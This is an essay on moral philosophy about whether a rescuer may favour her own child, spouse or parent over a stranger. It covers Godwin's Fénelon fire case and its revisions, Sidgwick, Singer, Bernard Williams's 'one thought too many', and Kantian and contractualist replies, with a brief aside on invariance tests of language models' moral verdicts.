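# Partiality Toward Family and Friends versus Impartial Morality in Dilemma Judgments

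## What do partiality and impartiality mean in a rescue dilemma?

Partiality, in moral philosophy, means giving more weight to some people's interests because of one's relationship to them. Parents do this daily, and most people would think badly of a parent who did not. Impartiality is harder to define, but modern moral theories commonly treat some form of it as basic, holding that everyone matters equally, regardless of whose friend or daughter they are. People mostly honour both ideas in ordinary life, but rescue dilemmas force a choice between them because the rescuer can save one life or another, not both. Philosophers have argued over such cases at least since 1793, when William Godwin denied that a man at a fire should prefer his own mother.

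Suppose a house is on fire and a rescuer has time to reach only one of two rooms, each with one person inside. In version A, both people are strangers to the rescuer. In version B, one of them is her child. So that only the relationship differs, both people are nine years old in each version and have the same chance of survival, and the rescuer runs the same risk whichever room she chooses.

The rescuer makes the choice, and the detachment of someone who judges it afterwards does not settle what the rescuer may care about. For example, a neighbour with no tie to either child can be completely detached and still conclude that the mother ought to have saved her daughter.

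Philosophers disagree about whether the rescuer in Version A must toss a coin. Tim Henning discusses such cases in *From Choice to Chance?* and reports that many writers in ethics and economics think morality requires a fair lottery. The philosopher John Broome argues that since the rescuer cannot satisfy both claims, an equal chance at least gives each person a sort of surrogate satisfaction. Henning objects that if several hungry people want a single can of food, handing each of them a can opener does not give anyone a share of the food. He also argues that a person awaiting rescue has no reason to prefer a coin toss to a name the rescuer wrote down earlier, as long as she thinks that name is as likely to be hers as the other person's. He concludes that nobody has yet shown the lottery to be a duty, though the rescuer is free to hold one.

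He stipulates that his cases involve no special ties. So even someone who insists on tossing the coin in version A has taken no position on version B, where most people would find it monstrous for a mother to stop and toss it.

### Impartial in what respect, and toward whom?

The word "partial" sounds like an accusation. John Cottingham, in *The ethical credentials of partiality*, traces this bad sense to courts and public office. The first meaning in the Oxford English Dictionary is unduly favouring one side in a suit. A judge who rules for her cousin is partial in that sense, and hardly anyone would defend her. But the mother at the burning house is not hearing a case, so calling her partial should not imply that she did something wrong. The discussion needs a definition that leaves open whether impartiality is a good thing.

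According to the philosopher Bernard Gert, a person is impartial toward a group in a certain respect if and only if her actions in that respect are not influenced at all by which members of the group gain or lose from them. We therefore can't say whether someone is impartial without specifying both the group and the respect.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) gives the example of a university professor who has five children and also sits on a hiring committee. She is impartial among her children in the care she gives them, but she favors them over other people's children in that care. On the committee, she is impartial among the job candidates. These attitudes are consistent, though the two kinds of impartiality work differently. She judges candidates by merit, but merit should not affect how she cares for her children, and a mother who gave the cleverest child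 the best food would be a bad mother.

In version A, a rescuer who simply runs to the nearer room is impartial between the two strangers in choosing whom to save. In version B, a mother who runs to one room because her daughter is in it is partial between the same two people in that choice. If both rooms held her children, most people would expect her to be impartial again.

Calling her partial in version B is not yet a criticism, because Gert's definition is purely formal. Suppose a father has promised a family heirloom to one of his two sons, and then flips a coin for it. He is impartial between his sons, but he is wrong to flip the coin because he made a promise. The same encyclopedia article describes a serial killer who chooses victims for their resemblance to a celebrity, and who may be perfectly impartial about their jobs and religions. Impartiality in this sense can be admirable,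 irrelevant or wicked, depending on which fact a person ignores and in what kind of choice. The dispute over version B is about whether a rescuer ought to ignore the fact that "she is my daughter".

### Three places where impartiality can enter

People who agree that morality is impartial may mean different things by "impartial". In *When Is Impartiality Morally Appropriate?*, Brad Hooker distinguishes between applying moral rules impartially, using impartial benevolence as the direct guide to each decision, and assessing the rules themselves impartially.

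Impartial benevolence is the kind of impartiality that conflicts directly with the mother's partiality. It means counting a benefit to any one person exactly as much as a benefit of the same size to any other, so a mother who let it settle all her choices would see no difference between version A and version B. Hooker thinks few people could accept its consequences, since a person guided by it alone would give up both kidneys and her heart if three others would live as a result, and would secretly give her employer's money to a famine charity whenever she could get away with it. He thinks it is the right guide for certain offices, such as running the United Nations' food programme, so long as the official also keeps to the ordinary prohibitions on murder, fraud and the like. He rejects it as a guide to how people use their own time and money.

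Someone can reject this kind of impartiality and still accept the other two. Hooker discusses rules that tell people to use their own time or resources to help family and friends rather than people they have no connection with, when the benefit would be about equal. A parent who follows such a rule at the burning house is not impartial between the two children by Gert's definition, because the parent's choice depends on which child benefits. On Hooker's account, the parent can still apply the rule impartially by going solely by the distinctions it marks as relevant. Similarly, an employer whose rule is to reward productivity applies it impartially if output alone decides who gets more, and partially if she overestimates the output of workers she likes.

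A rule that parents should put their own children first can be followed impartially or partially. The rule distinguishes between one's own child and someone else's. A father applies it impartially if he would have tried just as hard to save the son he finds difficult as the daughter he dotes on, and if he accepts that the other child's mother, in his place, would have been right to leave his daughter and save her own child. He applies it partially if he claims the rule for himself and denounces her for following it. In a later formulation, from 2013, Hooker counts an application as partial only where the person's partiality conflicts with the distinctions in the rule. The father can therefore act out of love and still apply the rule impartially, as long as he does what the rule requires.

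This shows that putting one's own child first need not mean making an exception of oneself. It does not show that the rule is a good one, since a person could apply a rule of rescuing members of his own race first just as evenly. Hooker therefore limits his claim to good rules, and adds that applying terrible rules impartially may be worse than applying them partially.

Impartiality also matters in judging which moral rules are good. Hooker holds that the right rules are the ones a person can defend without giving extra weight to benefits for herself, her family or her group. He then notes that this condition is too weak. Someone with no songwriter friends who ranks moral rules by how well they serve the best songwriters gives her own connections no weight, but still arrives at absurd rules. The natural fix is to count everyone's good equally when assessing the rules, although Hooker concedes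 that appeals to impartiality alone cannot decide between this and, say, giving priority to the worst off.

Rule consequentialists, who judge rules by the results of people's generally accepting them, defend letting parents favour their children on the basis of equal concern for all. Hooker argues that personal relationships are among the central goods of a human life, that they could not survive without partiality, and that each new generation would be born with the instinct for it, so suppressing it would take endless effort. Opponents of rule consequentialism often reach the same verdict about a mother who saves her daughter but explain it differently. They think her reason to save her daughter needs no impartial justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on impartiality locates the deepest disagreement between the camps in whether there is any morally admirable partiality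 that does not reduce to something impartial.

### Reasons that only the parent has

People who think that the mother has a reason of her own usually describe it as a special obligation, a duty to particular people that comes from a relationship, promise or role. (Philosophers also call those that come from relationships associative duties.) Two cases in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* show how these differ from duties owed to everyone. If you see someone slip poison into the drink of the woman beside you at a bar, you must warn her. Anyone who saw it would have the same duty, and your seat only puts you in a position to carry it out. But if you promised a friend to remind him, whenever he reaches for a drink, that he has given up alcohol for Lent, you have a duty to speak up partly because you promised. A bystander who knew he had given up alcohol would not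 have that duty.

In version A, the rescuer's duty is like the duty to warn about the poison. She has it because she is at the door, and a postman in her place would have it too. In version B, she has the same general duty toward both children. If special obligations exist, she also has a duty toward one of them that the postman would not have.

Philosophers mark the difference by sorting reasons into agent-neutral ones, which are the same for everyone, and agent-relative ones, which refer back to the person who has them. Suppose that Peter and Paul could each buy Mary a dinner she would enjoy. Her enjoyment gives both men a reason to do it, but Peter is also her friend, which gives him a second reason that Paul lacks. Philip Pettit proposed a test, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, by which a reason is agent-relative if nobody can state it in full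 without a pronoun that refers back to the person who has it. If a child will die in a room, a mother and a postman share a reason to act, but if the child is hers, she has a further reason that she can state in full only by saying "my child."

Not every reason that favours one's own family is agent-relative. If I phone a friend only because the call would make somebody happy, the reason is agent-neutral, and I have just as good a reason to phone a stranger who would enjoy the call as much. Likewise, the postman can also weigh the fact that a child's mother would be heartbroken, which is presumably true of both children in the house. Someone who defends the mother's choice by pointing to the grief it prevents has not yet appealed to a special obligation.

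### Required, permitted or wrong

A judge might say that saving the daughter in version B is required, permitted or wrong. If it is required, a mother who saves the stranger instead does wrong; if it is merely permitted, she may save either child. The debate over partiality often conflates these first two verdicts. Benjamin Lange (2022), in *The ethics of partiality*, distinguishes them because a permission to favour one's intimates and a duty to do so need separate defences. Someone who accepts such permissions but rejects the duties must say that a mother who passed her daughter's door to save the stranger did nothing wrong. Lange suggests that most people believe in both permissions and duties. As an example of a duty, he describes a rescuer who can help either a sister or a stranger, and who might have to help the sister even if the stranger's need is more urgent.

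"Permitted" is the most ambiguous of the three, because two people can agree on it in version B for opposite reasons, and their answers won't show which reason each holds. One thinks the family tie gives the mother a moral licence to favour her daughter. The other thinks the tie counts for nothing. She may be an act consequentialist, who holds that an act is right if no alternative would have better results, with everyone's good counting equally. The two rescues in version B have equally good results, so she permits either one.

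These views disagree when the stakes are unequal. Suppose the mother could do slightly more good by saving the stranger, perhaps because the stranger would live a few years longer. Setting side effects aside, the act consequentialist says that saving the daughter is wrong. Lange, by contrast, allows that a person might permissibly give a friend two units of happiness when a stranger could have had five. Hooker goes further and holds that a person should benefit her child even when she could give a stranger a somewhat greater benefit. But he thinks it would be wrong to give one's mother an extra minute of happy life when a stranger could have had an extra decade. Between the clear cases, he sees a large grey area with unclear borders.

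So calling the mother "wrong" can mean two different things. It may mean that she passed up a better result, which requires the stakes to be unequal. Or it may mean that, when the stakes are equal, she owed both children an equal chance and should have flipped a coin, regardless of her tie to one of them. It also matters that the mother uses her own strength and takes the risk herself. Hooker, following Cottingham, ties the duty of partiality to resources that belong to the person giving them, and a firefighter on shift could less easily claim that the rescue was hers to give.

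An invariance test checks whether a language model, an AI system trained to produce text, gives the same verdict on a case after an edit that should make no difference. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) insist that the edit preserve the morally relevant structure of the case, since otherwise a new verdict may reflect a real change in the case. Versions A and B differ in a single fact, and whether a model that changes its verdict between them has made a mistake depends on whether "she is my daughter" is part of that structure.

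## Does Godwin's fire case show that a mother has no special claim?

In *An Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* (1793), the English philosopher William Godwin imagined a fire at the palace of François Fénelon, the archbishop of Cambrai and author of *Telemachus* (1699). A rescuer has time to save either Fénelon or his chambermaid. Fénelon has conceived *Telemachus* but not yet written it, so the book would be lost if he died. Godwin held that the rescuer should save Fénelon, because the book would cure thousands of readers of some error or vice, and each of them would then do good to others.

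Godwin then made the chambermaid the rescuer's wife, mother or benefactor, and kept the same answer. He asked what magic there was in the pronoun "my" "to overturn the decisions of everlasting truth". *William Godwin* (2020), a chapter in the Cambridge volume *Mary Wollstonecraft in Context*, quotes the line in that first form. Many readers know a later version, with a valet, a father and "impartial truth", which The Ethics of Suicide Digital Archive's *William Godwin* prints under the date 1793. In that version, Godwin also says that the valet ought to choose his own death over Fénelon's.

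Godwin did not number his steps, but the argument needs five premises:

1. If a rescuer can save only one of two people, she has a reason to save the one whose survival would do more for the general good.
2. Fénelon's survival would do more for the general good than the chambermaid's.
3. That remains true if the chambermaid is the rescuer's mother.
4. "She is my mother" gives the rescuer no reason of its own to set against the general good.
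5. When the general good favours one act and nothing weighs against it, a person must do that act.

Therefore the rescuer must save Fénelon and let her mother die.

Someone who thinks that usefulness should never decide who gets rescued denies premise 1, and might toss a coin even if the chambermaid were a stranger. Someone who doubts that we can rank lives, or predict what they will produce, denies premise 2. A rescuer at the palace door, for example, could hardly know what an unwritten book would do for its readers. Some consequentialists deny premise 3 because they think family affection does so much good that letting one's mother burn has bad effects that letting a stranger burn does not. People who believe in special obligations deny premise 4. Those who agree with Lange that a person may sometimes favour a friend, even when this does somewhat less good overall, can deny premise 5.

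Premise 4 is the one that bears on a mother's special claim, and Godwin nearly assumed it when he defined justice as impartial treatment that depends only on the qualities of the person who receives a benefit and the capacity of the person who gives it. A family tie is neither of these, so anyone who accepts the definition must accept that a woman's being "my" mother makes no difference to justice. But someone who believes in special obligations has no reason to accept the definition.

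Godwin also gave arguments for this conclusion. One objection was that I owe my father for keeping me alive in infancy. Godwin replied that a benefit deserves esteem because it shows a good disposition, which is equally good whoever received the benefit. He added that another man and I cannot both be right to prefer our own benefactors, since mine cannot be both better and worse than his. But that follows only if preferring someone means judging him the better man. A mother who saves her daughter instead of another child need not think her daughter better. If some reasons are agent-relative, she is right, and the other child's mother would have been right to make the opposite choice. Godwin also pointed out that my father may be a fool, a liar or a profligate, and that his being mine does not improve him. A partialist can agree, since she does not claim that being my father makes him a better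 man.

Robert Lamb points out in *The Foundations of Godwinian Impartiality* (2006) that Godwin gives two reasons for choosing Fénelon. The first, which is the only clearly consequentialist one, is the good that the book will do. The second is that Fénelon is a man of more worth, further removed from a mere animal and capable of a more refined happiness. If Fénelon had already published *Telemachus* and would never write again, the first reason would no longer apply, but the second would. A reader who dislikes ranking people by refinement can drop the second reason, since the five premises rely only on the general good.

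### How much would "my" have to weigh?

In Godwin's fire case, Fénelon is more useful to the world, while the chambermaid is the rescuer's mother. Godwin's verdict therefore doesn't show whether the relationship counts for nothing or only for less than Fénelon's usefulness.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Fénelon's survival is worth 1,000 to the general good and the mother's 100. The rescuer multiplies the mother's figure by some weight because the woman is her own mother. The last column replaces Fénelon with a stranger whose survival is worth 100.

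| Weight on "my mother" | The mother then counts as | Against Fénelon (1,000) | Against a stranger (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | save Fénelon | either |
| 5 | 500 | save Fénelon | save the mother |
| 10 | 1,000 | either | save the mother |
| 20 | 2,000 | save the mother | save the mother |

The top row shows Godwin's own view. But a rescuer who counts her mother five times as heavily as a stranger also saves Fénelon, even though she clearly thinks that "my" matters. Agreeing with Godwin about the fire therefore commits a person only to counting her mother less than ten times as heavily as a stranger.

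Defenders of partiality could accept that limit. In Lange's example, choosing two units of happiness for a friend over five for a stranger requires counting the friend's happiness only 2.5 times as much. Hooker's example of going too far, choosing a minute for one's mother over a decade for a stranger, would require a weight of more than five million. So someone could consistently agree with Godwin about the palace fire and with Lange about friends.

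The threshold of ten also depends on how a partialist applies the weight. If 60 of the mother's 100 is the value of her life to her and the other 40 is what she does for other people, a partialist might weight only the 60, and the weight would then have to exceed 16. She might instead add a fixed bonus because the woman in the fire is her mother, and that bonus would have to exceed 900. Someone who thinks that no book could justify leaving one's mother in a fire will say that there is no such number, and that the multiplication misdescribes her view.

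If both lives are instead worth 100, premise 2 is false and the argument no longer yields a verdict. It neither requires the rescuer to save the stranger nor gives an objection to saving the mother. Godwin would still say that the family tie is no reason to pick her, but he would only be repeating premise 4, which the fire case does not establish. He gave such cases little thought. In the later text of the same chapter, discussing how to divide charity, he remarked that two men could scarcely ever have exactly equal claims. Apart from the family tie, the two nine-year-olds in version B do have exactly equal claims, so giving the tie any weight above 1 would decide between them. The fire case shows at most that a special claim of moderate strength can be outweighed, not that a mother has no such claim.

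### What Godwin took back

Godwin revised the book twice, and Pamela Clemit's *Political Justice*, a description of the manuscript, dates the new editions to November 1795 and December 1797. The chambermaid became a valet and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin* (2000) notes, the mother became a father. Scholars have offered several explanations for these changes. Mary Wollstonecraft, the feminist writer whom Godwin married in March 1797, probably did not prompt the change to a father, because it already appeared in the second edition and he renewed his brief acquaintance with her only in January 1796.

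The revisions also gave feeling and family affection a larger part in moral reasoning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin* attributes part of the trouble with the first edition to its early chapters being printed before Godwin had seen where his argument led. In 1800 he listed the edition's main errors: he had paid too little attention to pleasure and pain as the basis of morality, had not seen that feeling, rather than judgment, moves people to act, and had condemned "the private affections" without qualification. He credited David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* with correcting the last two.

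Samuel Parr, a clergyman and friend of Godwin's, attacked him all the same. In the Spital Sermon, preached before the Lord Mayor of London on 15 April 1800, Parr denounced "universal philanthropy", the doctrine that people should act for the good of all mankind. He warned that it could become a "cloke" for people who feel nothing where others feel, and who neglect the limited good that others visibly do. In his notes he passed on a remark that Godwin had conceded so many lesser points that he could scarcely defend his main one.

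Godwin, in *Thoughts Occasioned By The Perusal Of Dr. Parr's Spital Sermon* (1801), replied by separating the motive of an act from the criterion that makes it virtuous. He had always held that justice and ordinary morality mostly recommend the same outward acts, such as providing for one's own children before strangers. His mistake, he now said, concerned the motive. A father ought to look after his children out of love, and need not think of the general good as he does so. But his care is virtuous only so far as it serves the general good, which it usually does, since he knows his children's wants and is well placed to meet them. Later philosophers similarly distinguish a criterion of rightness, which is what makes an act right, from a decision procedure, which is how a person should think when choosing.

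Godwin was less strict about the fire case than his reputation suggests. He imagined saving his father "without pause or hesitation", even though this would do less for the general good. He thought few people would blame him severely, because the feeling that moved him would lead to a thousand other good acts. This concession is only about blame, and the act could still be wrong. Bernard Williams later objected to any theory that makes such a rescuer stop to reflect.

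His next concession concerned the act itself. He now held that a rescuer must weigh the value of saving Fénelon against the value of a habit of affection, which repeatedly does good, and that the answer depends on how unequal the alternatives are. Using the invented numbers, suppose that leaving one's mother to die would damage the habit so badly that the world lost 950 in later benefits. The general good would then favour saving the mother by 1,050 to 1,000. If the two lives were equal in value, any damage to the habit would be enough to favour saving her. Godwin did not do this calculation or say whether he expected it to favour Fénelon.

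He also complained that Parr imagined a son saving his father out of passion but Fénelon out of cold calculation. He thought a man who saved Fénelon without an ardent love of his excellence and without eagerness for the welfare of millions would be "a monster".

Godwin thought that he had chosen a poor example, because the benefits of a book are too remote to strike the imagination. He said that better examples would have been Lucius Junius Brutus, whose sons plotted against the Roman republic, or Bonaparte, on the assumption that Bonaparte alone could prevent both despotism and anarchy. Those cases make the verdict easier to accept, but only because so much more depends on the person saved. A rescuer who gave "my" a weight of fifty might still save Bonaparte, so we learn even less from that example about whether the family tie has any weight.

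Readers have disagreed about how much of Godwin's original position survived his reply to Parr. Sydney Smith, in *Review of Thoughts Occasioned by the Perusal of Dr. Parr's Spital Sermon* (1802–03), was glad that Godwin had given up general utility as the immediate motive of action. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the concessions to Parr could undermine the link between truth and justice on which *Political Justice* depends. Lamb thinks that the argument stayed the same through all three editions and that Godwin remained firmly committed to impartiality in the reply.

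Lamb is right that Godwin kept his criterion. Godwin wrote that he saw no cause to change the principle of justice, and he warned himself against loving a parent or child so much as to encroach on "an important and paramount public good". But his verdict changed more than Lamb suggests. In 1793 he held that it made no difference that the chambermaid was the rescuer's mother. By 1801 he allowed that it could, but only because of what family affection does for everybody, so any claim the mother had still rested on the public good.

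### From Godwin to Sidgwick and Singer

In the later editions Godwin advised his readers to judge their neighbours as "an impartial spectator, of an angelic nature" would. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued for a similar impartiality without appealing to such a spectator. In *The Methods of Ethics* he called it self-evident that any one individual's good matters no more than any other's "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe". He added that, as a rational being, he was bound to aim at good generally and not merely at a part of it.

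Sidgwick's statement about the Universe concerns what matters, while his statement about rational beings concerns what to do. A mother can accept that her daughter's life is no more important than the other child's from the point of view of the Universe, and still ask why she should choose from that point of view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on impartiality quotes Thomas Nagel making this objection in 2023. He grants that everyone's good is equally important from that point of view, but asks whether this should dominate our practical reasoning, given that we each have our own life to live. The article also notes that Sidgwick's phrase "as a rational being" leaves unclear whether he meant a demand of reason or only of morality. If he meant only morality, a mother who saved her daughter at the cost of a greater good might be acting wrongly but not irrationally. On either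 reading, the fact that the child is hers stops counting only if we add the claim that a person must aim at good generally, and Godwin's question about the magic in the word "my" gives no argument for that claim.

Peter Singer, an Australian philosopher in the same utilitarian tradition, applied the idea to how people in rich countries spend their money. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) he argued that people who can prevent something bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance ought to do so, however far away the victims are. Godwin had partly anticipated this argument. He regarded property as a trust, so the owner may not spend a shilling of it on a whim, and in 1801 he wanted people to devote part of their energies to "the natives of distant climates". *William Godwin and the defence of impartialist ethics* (Singer, Cannold and Kuhse, 1995) returns to the fire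 case and its critics, and concludes that the modern debate adds little to the earlier one.

When Singer's mother developed Alzheimer's, he spent money on her care. Critics accused him of inconsistency, since the money could have done far more good for strangers. In a 1999 *New Yorker* profile, he told Michael Specter that such questions were perhaps harder than he had thought, because it is different when the patient is your own mother.

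Singer's conduct does not refute the argument. None of the five premises predicts what he or anyone else will do, and a smoker can be right about the dangers of smoking. Singer could also reply, as Godwin did to Parr, that he acted from a disposition worth having, even if this particular spending failed the test. The episode is better evidence of how demanding the principle is. If a man who had defended it for decades did not follow it when his mother was ill, few others are likely to, and anyone deciding what to teach children needs to take that into account.

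Someone who thinks Singer did the right thing, not just something forgivable, does have an objection to Godwin, because she believes a mother's needs can outweigh a greater benefit to strangers. But she would have the same objection if the son had never read any philosophy.

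## What did Bernard Williams mean by “one thought too many”?

Godwin told Parr that he would save his father without stopping to think, but he still held that only the general good could make such an act right. The British philosopher Bernard Williams (1929–2003) doubted that love could supply the motive for an act while impartial principle supplied its justification. His best-known objection takes up about a page of "Persons, Character and Morality", a 1976 essay reprinted in *Moral Luck* (1981), and philosophers still disagree about what the objection was.

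The example comes from the legal philosopher Charles Fried. A man can save one of two people in equal danger, at no risk to himself, and one of them is his wife. Fried thought it absurd to insist that the man treat both equally, perhaps by tossing a coin, but he thought he had to explain why. He argued that the accident is itself random enough to satisfy fairness, as long as the man holds no office such as ship's captain. Callcut (2005) spells out Fried's reasoning in *Tough Love*: the stranger's spouse could just as easily have been the one on deck, so the man's preference is no more unfair than a lottery.

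Williams found it strange that Fried thought a refusal to toss a coin needed an answer. He also thought this answer was a poor one. That the person who drowns might have had their own husband or wife there to rescue them is too little comfort to count as fairness, and an unmarried stranger does not have even that. Williams thought we should take the randomness of such disasters as a reminder that some situations lie beyond justification.

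Williams accepted that "she is my wife" explains the man's choice to save her, and that this explanation ought to silence criticism. He objected to justifying the choice further with a moral principle that a man may save his wife in situations of this kind. Adding that principle gives the man "one thought too many". His wife might have hoped that his motivating thought, fully spelled out, would be only that she was his wife, and not also that it is permissible to save one's wife in such situations.

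The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) connects the remark with Williams's attack on a principle he called "obligation out, obligation in", according to which every particular obligation must come from a general one. On this principle, I must help the man bleeding in front of me because everyone must help in emergencies. Williams thought such general duties spread. Once I have a duty to further good causes, I need an excuse for an idle afternoon, and since only another duty can excuse me, I end up inventing a duty to myself. The article adds that the general duty explains very little, since someone who really wondered why a man should rescue his wife would not learn much from hearing that husbands in general should.

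### Why deep attachments come first

Williams based the remark on a view of what keeps people going. He called some of a person's commitments ground projects. *The Ethical Philosophy of Bernard Williams* (Alan Thomas, 2024) quotes his definition: "Some project or objective with which the agent is deeply identified". Williams observed that people whose lives have a point seldom ask what it is, and that fairly ordinary concerns can provide one. A marriage or a child can be a ground project.

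His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person has no reason to do anything, including what morality asks, unless he has some reason to go on living.
2. His ground projects give him that reason, and for most people they include deep attachments to particular people.
3. Deep attachments lead people to act in ways that do not express an impartial view and that sometimes conflict with it.
4. So a person who always put the impartial view first would have to be ready to give up the very things that give him a reason to care about it.

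Williams concluded that no one whose life has enough substance to sustain a concern for morality can give the impartial view supreme importance.

The argument is strong against anyone who wants people to discount their attachments all the time, since few of us could live like that. It is weaker against someone who thinks morality overrides an attachment only in rare emergencies. Widowers usually go on living and keeping their promises. A man could therefore accept steps 1 and 2 and still think he must save five strangers instead of his wife if he ever had to choose.

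The argument also protects whatever a person cares about most, which need not be his family. In another of Williams's examples, a painter loosely based on Gauguin abandons his wife and children for his art, which is his ground project. Williams thought that only success could justify the choice. The argument therefore gives a mother a reason to save her daughter from a burning house if the daughter is central to her life, but it gives much less reason to a father who cares mainly about his work. Anyone who thinks the father still owes it to his daughter to save her needs a different argument.

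Thomas brings out a further part of Williams's case, about deliberation. If I want to know whether a bridge is safe, it does not matter who is asking, because anyone with the same evidence should reach the same answer. But if I am deciding whether to run into a burning room, I am deciding what I will do, and I decide from my own desires. Impartialists ask me to step back from those desires and treat them as one set among everyone's. They may then permit me to pay special attention to my own life. Williams thought that if I need permission to return to my own concerns, the inquiry has already gone wrong.

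### What exactly is the man's mistake?

Many readers think the man's mistake is that he consults a principle while his wife is drowning, which is slow and rather cold. He can easily correct this mistake by settling the question beforehand and simply jumping in when the time comes.

The phrase "fully spelled out" counts against this reading, because nobody's thoughts are fully spelled out in the middle of a rescue. Spelling out a man's motive means stating what he would say if he had time, including whatever he was relying on in the background. A man who decided last year that he was permitted to save his wife may think only "my wife!" as he dives, but the permission could still be part of the full explanation of why he dived.

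The philosopher Susan Wolf also rejects this reading in "One Thought Too Many: Love, Morality, and the Ordering of Commitment" (2012). According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of *Luck, Value, and Commitment*, the volume that contains her essay, she argues that moving the thought to a calmer moment does not answer Williams's question. He was asking whether people should be unconditionally committed to acting within the bounds of morality. If Wolf is right, a man who would save his wife only if morality permitted it has the same fault whether he thinks about permission during the rescue or in calm reflection.

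Wolf starts from what Williams called "the morality system", a conception of morality that he thought most of us partly share. It includes an impartial point of view from which people judge acts to be required, permitted or forbidden, and an unconditional commitment to obeying those judgments. Wolf questions the second element. She argues that moral values are not the only values, and that a commitment to one's family may be just as categorical in its own way, because it may be what sustains the desire to live. Where the two conflict, a person might reasonably say that morality is not more important than her family. Wolf asks whether it is immoral to be willing, in some unspecified range of cases, to risk offending against the impartial view, though she does not recommend ignoring it.

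The reviewer replies that if morality simply is the impartial point of view, then of course such willingness is immoral. The reviewer therefore takes Wolf to be asking whether it is acceptable in some non-moral sense, and to be answering yes for herself. The reviewer finds this position unstable. Once Wolf has denied that moral requirements always bind us, she has less reason to go on identifying morality with the impartial view, and a man who violates that view for his wife's sake may not be acting immorally. This objection seems fair, though it threatens Wolf's description of the man more than her defence of him. Wolf had already discussed the boundary between moral and other reasons in her 1992 essay "Morality and Partiality". She also has a practical worry, reported in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of her collected essays, *The Variety of Values*: if people think that morality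 overrides everything else, they will lack the freedom to live rewarding lives and will be less inclined to respect moral demands.

In Fried's case, both readings allow the same verdict, since nearly everyone agrees that the man may save his wife. The readings differ if he must choose between his wife and five strangers, and the correct impartial verdict is that saving his wife would be wrong. If Williams was complaining only about hesitation, the man should save the five without hesitating. If Wolf is right about the complaint, the man can accept that saving his wife would be morally wrong and still ask whether that settles what to do. Because Wolf disputes only the verdict's authority, she gives no direct support to someone who thinks that the verdict is mistaken and that a husband does no moral wrong in saving his wife.

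Nicholas Smyth's *Integration and authority* (2018) shifts the emphasis away from emergencies, arguing that Williams mainly wanted to know how people could integrate a moral theory into a recognisably human life. Williams later put his complaint in that general form. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bernard Williams*, he argues that living well requires deep dispositions, that a theory requires an abstract and impersonal view, and that nobody can make sense of the dispositions from within that view. He concludes that "there is no coherent ethical theory". A reader can be persuaded by the drowning wife example without accepting this much broader conclusion.

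### Can duty wait in the background?

Kantians, who follow Immanuel Kant in grounding morality in duty and respect for persons, have replied that Williams misunderstood the place of duty in a good person's life. Barbara Herman and Marcia Baron both argue that duty can serve as a limiting condition without supplying the motive. The man then saves his wife out of love, and his commitment to duty shows only in what he would do if saving her were wrong. Callcut calls this the "counterfactual condition".

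This reply fully answers the complaint about the moment of rescue, since the man need not think about permission. It can even deal with Williams's point about the man's motivating thought when "fully spelled out". A woman who goes to a concert because she loves the music would stay at home if the hall were on fire, but the absence of a fire is no part of her reason for going. Similarly, a Kantian can say that the permissibility of saving his wife is no part of the man's reason for diving in, although he would hold back if it were impermissible. Smyth reports a general consensus among contemporary Kantians that they have decisively answered Williams, and it is easy to see why.

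On this reply, however, a man whose love operates under a limiting condition would still let his wife drown if saving her were impermissible. This troubles Wolf, who asks whether a man ought to be like that. Callcut develops this concern with a variant in which the man is the ship's captain and must choose between his wife and a group of strangers. Callcut accepts that saving the wife now looks morally wrong, since a captain has a duty to treat his passengers fairly. But he denies that it is realistic or attractive to think of love as devotion that goes only as far as morality permits.

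Callcut is probably right that it is unrealistic, and many of us would forgive the captain who failed. But a captain who did his duty would not necessarily have loved his wife any less. If he saved the passengers and never recovered from losing her, his wife's friends might say that he should have chosen her, but they could hardly say that he did not love her. The Kantian can therefore keep the limiting condition, provided she admits how much a person can lose by meeting it.

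J. David Velleman, in "Love as a Moral Emotion" (1999), tries to remove the conflict by revising the account of love. He argues that love, like Kantian respect, responds to a person's value as a rational being but, unlike respect, also disarms our emotional defences. On this account, love gives the man no reason to prefer his wife, because the stranger has the same value. Velleman agrees that the man should save his wife, but says that the reasons, such as the couple's commitments to each other and their mutual dependence, "have nothing essentially to do with love".

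Callcut thinks this refutes the theory, since the obvious reason for the man to save his wife is that he loves her. He also objects that if really seeing a person's value means loving them, we must be failing to see the value of nearly everyone we know. Velleman's appeal to mutual commitment does have one advantage over Callcut's simpler reason, since it would explain why a man should save a wife he no longer loves. But it does little for the wife in Williams's example, who hoped her husband's reason would be about her rather than the terms of their marriage.

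### Does it help to make the rules impartial?

Contractualists hold that moral principles are those that people could agree on under suitable conditions. In T. M. Scanlon's version, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on impartiality, an act is wrong if every system of rules that no one could reasonably reject would forbid it. This test is impartial because everyone has the same standing to reject a rule, but the rules that pass may leave people plenty of room to favour their own family and friends.

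Suppose the rule allows people to save a husband or wife first. The stranger in the water has a reason to object, because he is about to drown. But the rule would also let him save his own wife first, and a rule that required coin tosses would burden everyone's closest relationships. This explanation is better than Fried's because it does not treat the accident as a lottery. A person with no family has a stronger complaint, since no one will ever use the rule to save him. A contractualist has to weigh that complaint against the burden on everyone else, and the answer is not obvious when the chance of needing such a rescue is so small.

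This reply is useful against anyone who thinks impartial morality must forbid the man to prefer his wife. It also fits the view that he need not consult the rules while she is drowning. But it does not satisfy Wolf, because the man would still stop if the rules did not permit him to prefer her. Williams anticipated this sort of reply, remarking that rule utilitarians might favour the idea that it is best for each person to look after his own, as with house insurance. He thought this kind of rationale still left the man with the extra thought.

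Scanlon has another argument that does engage with Wolf. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he imagines a friend who would steal a kidney for you if you needed one. Such a friend ought to make you uneasy, because apparently only his liking for you keeps him from stealing yours. Scanlon infers that a good friend also sees you as a person with claims on everyone, friend or not. If so, devotion without moral limits is not an ideal of friendship, and the limiting condition looks less like an intrusion.

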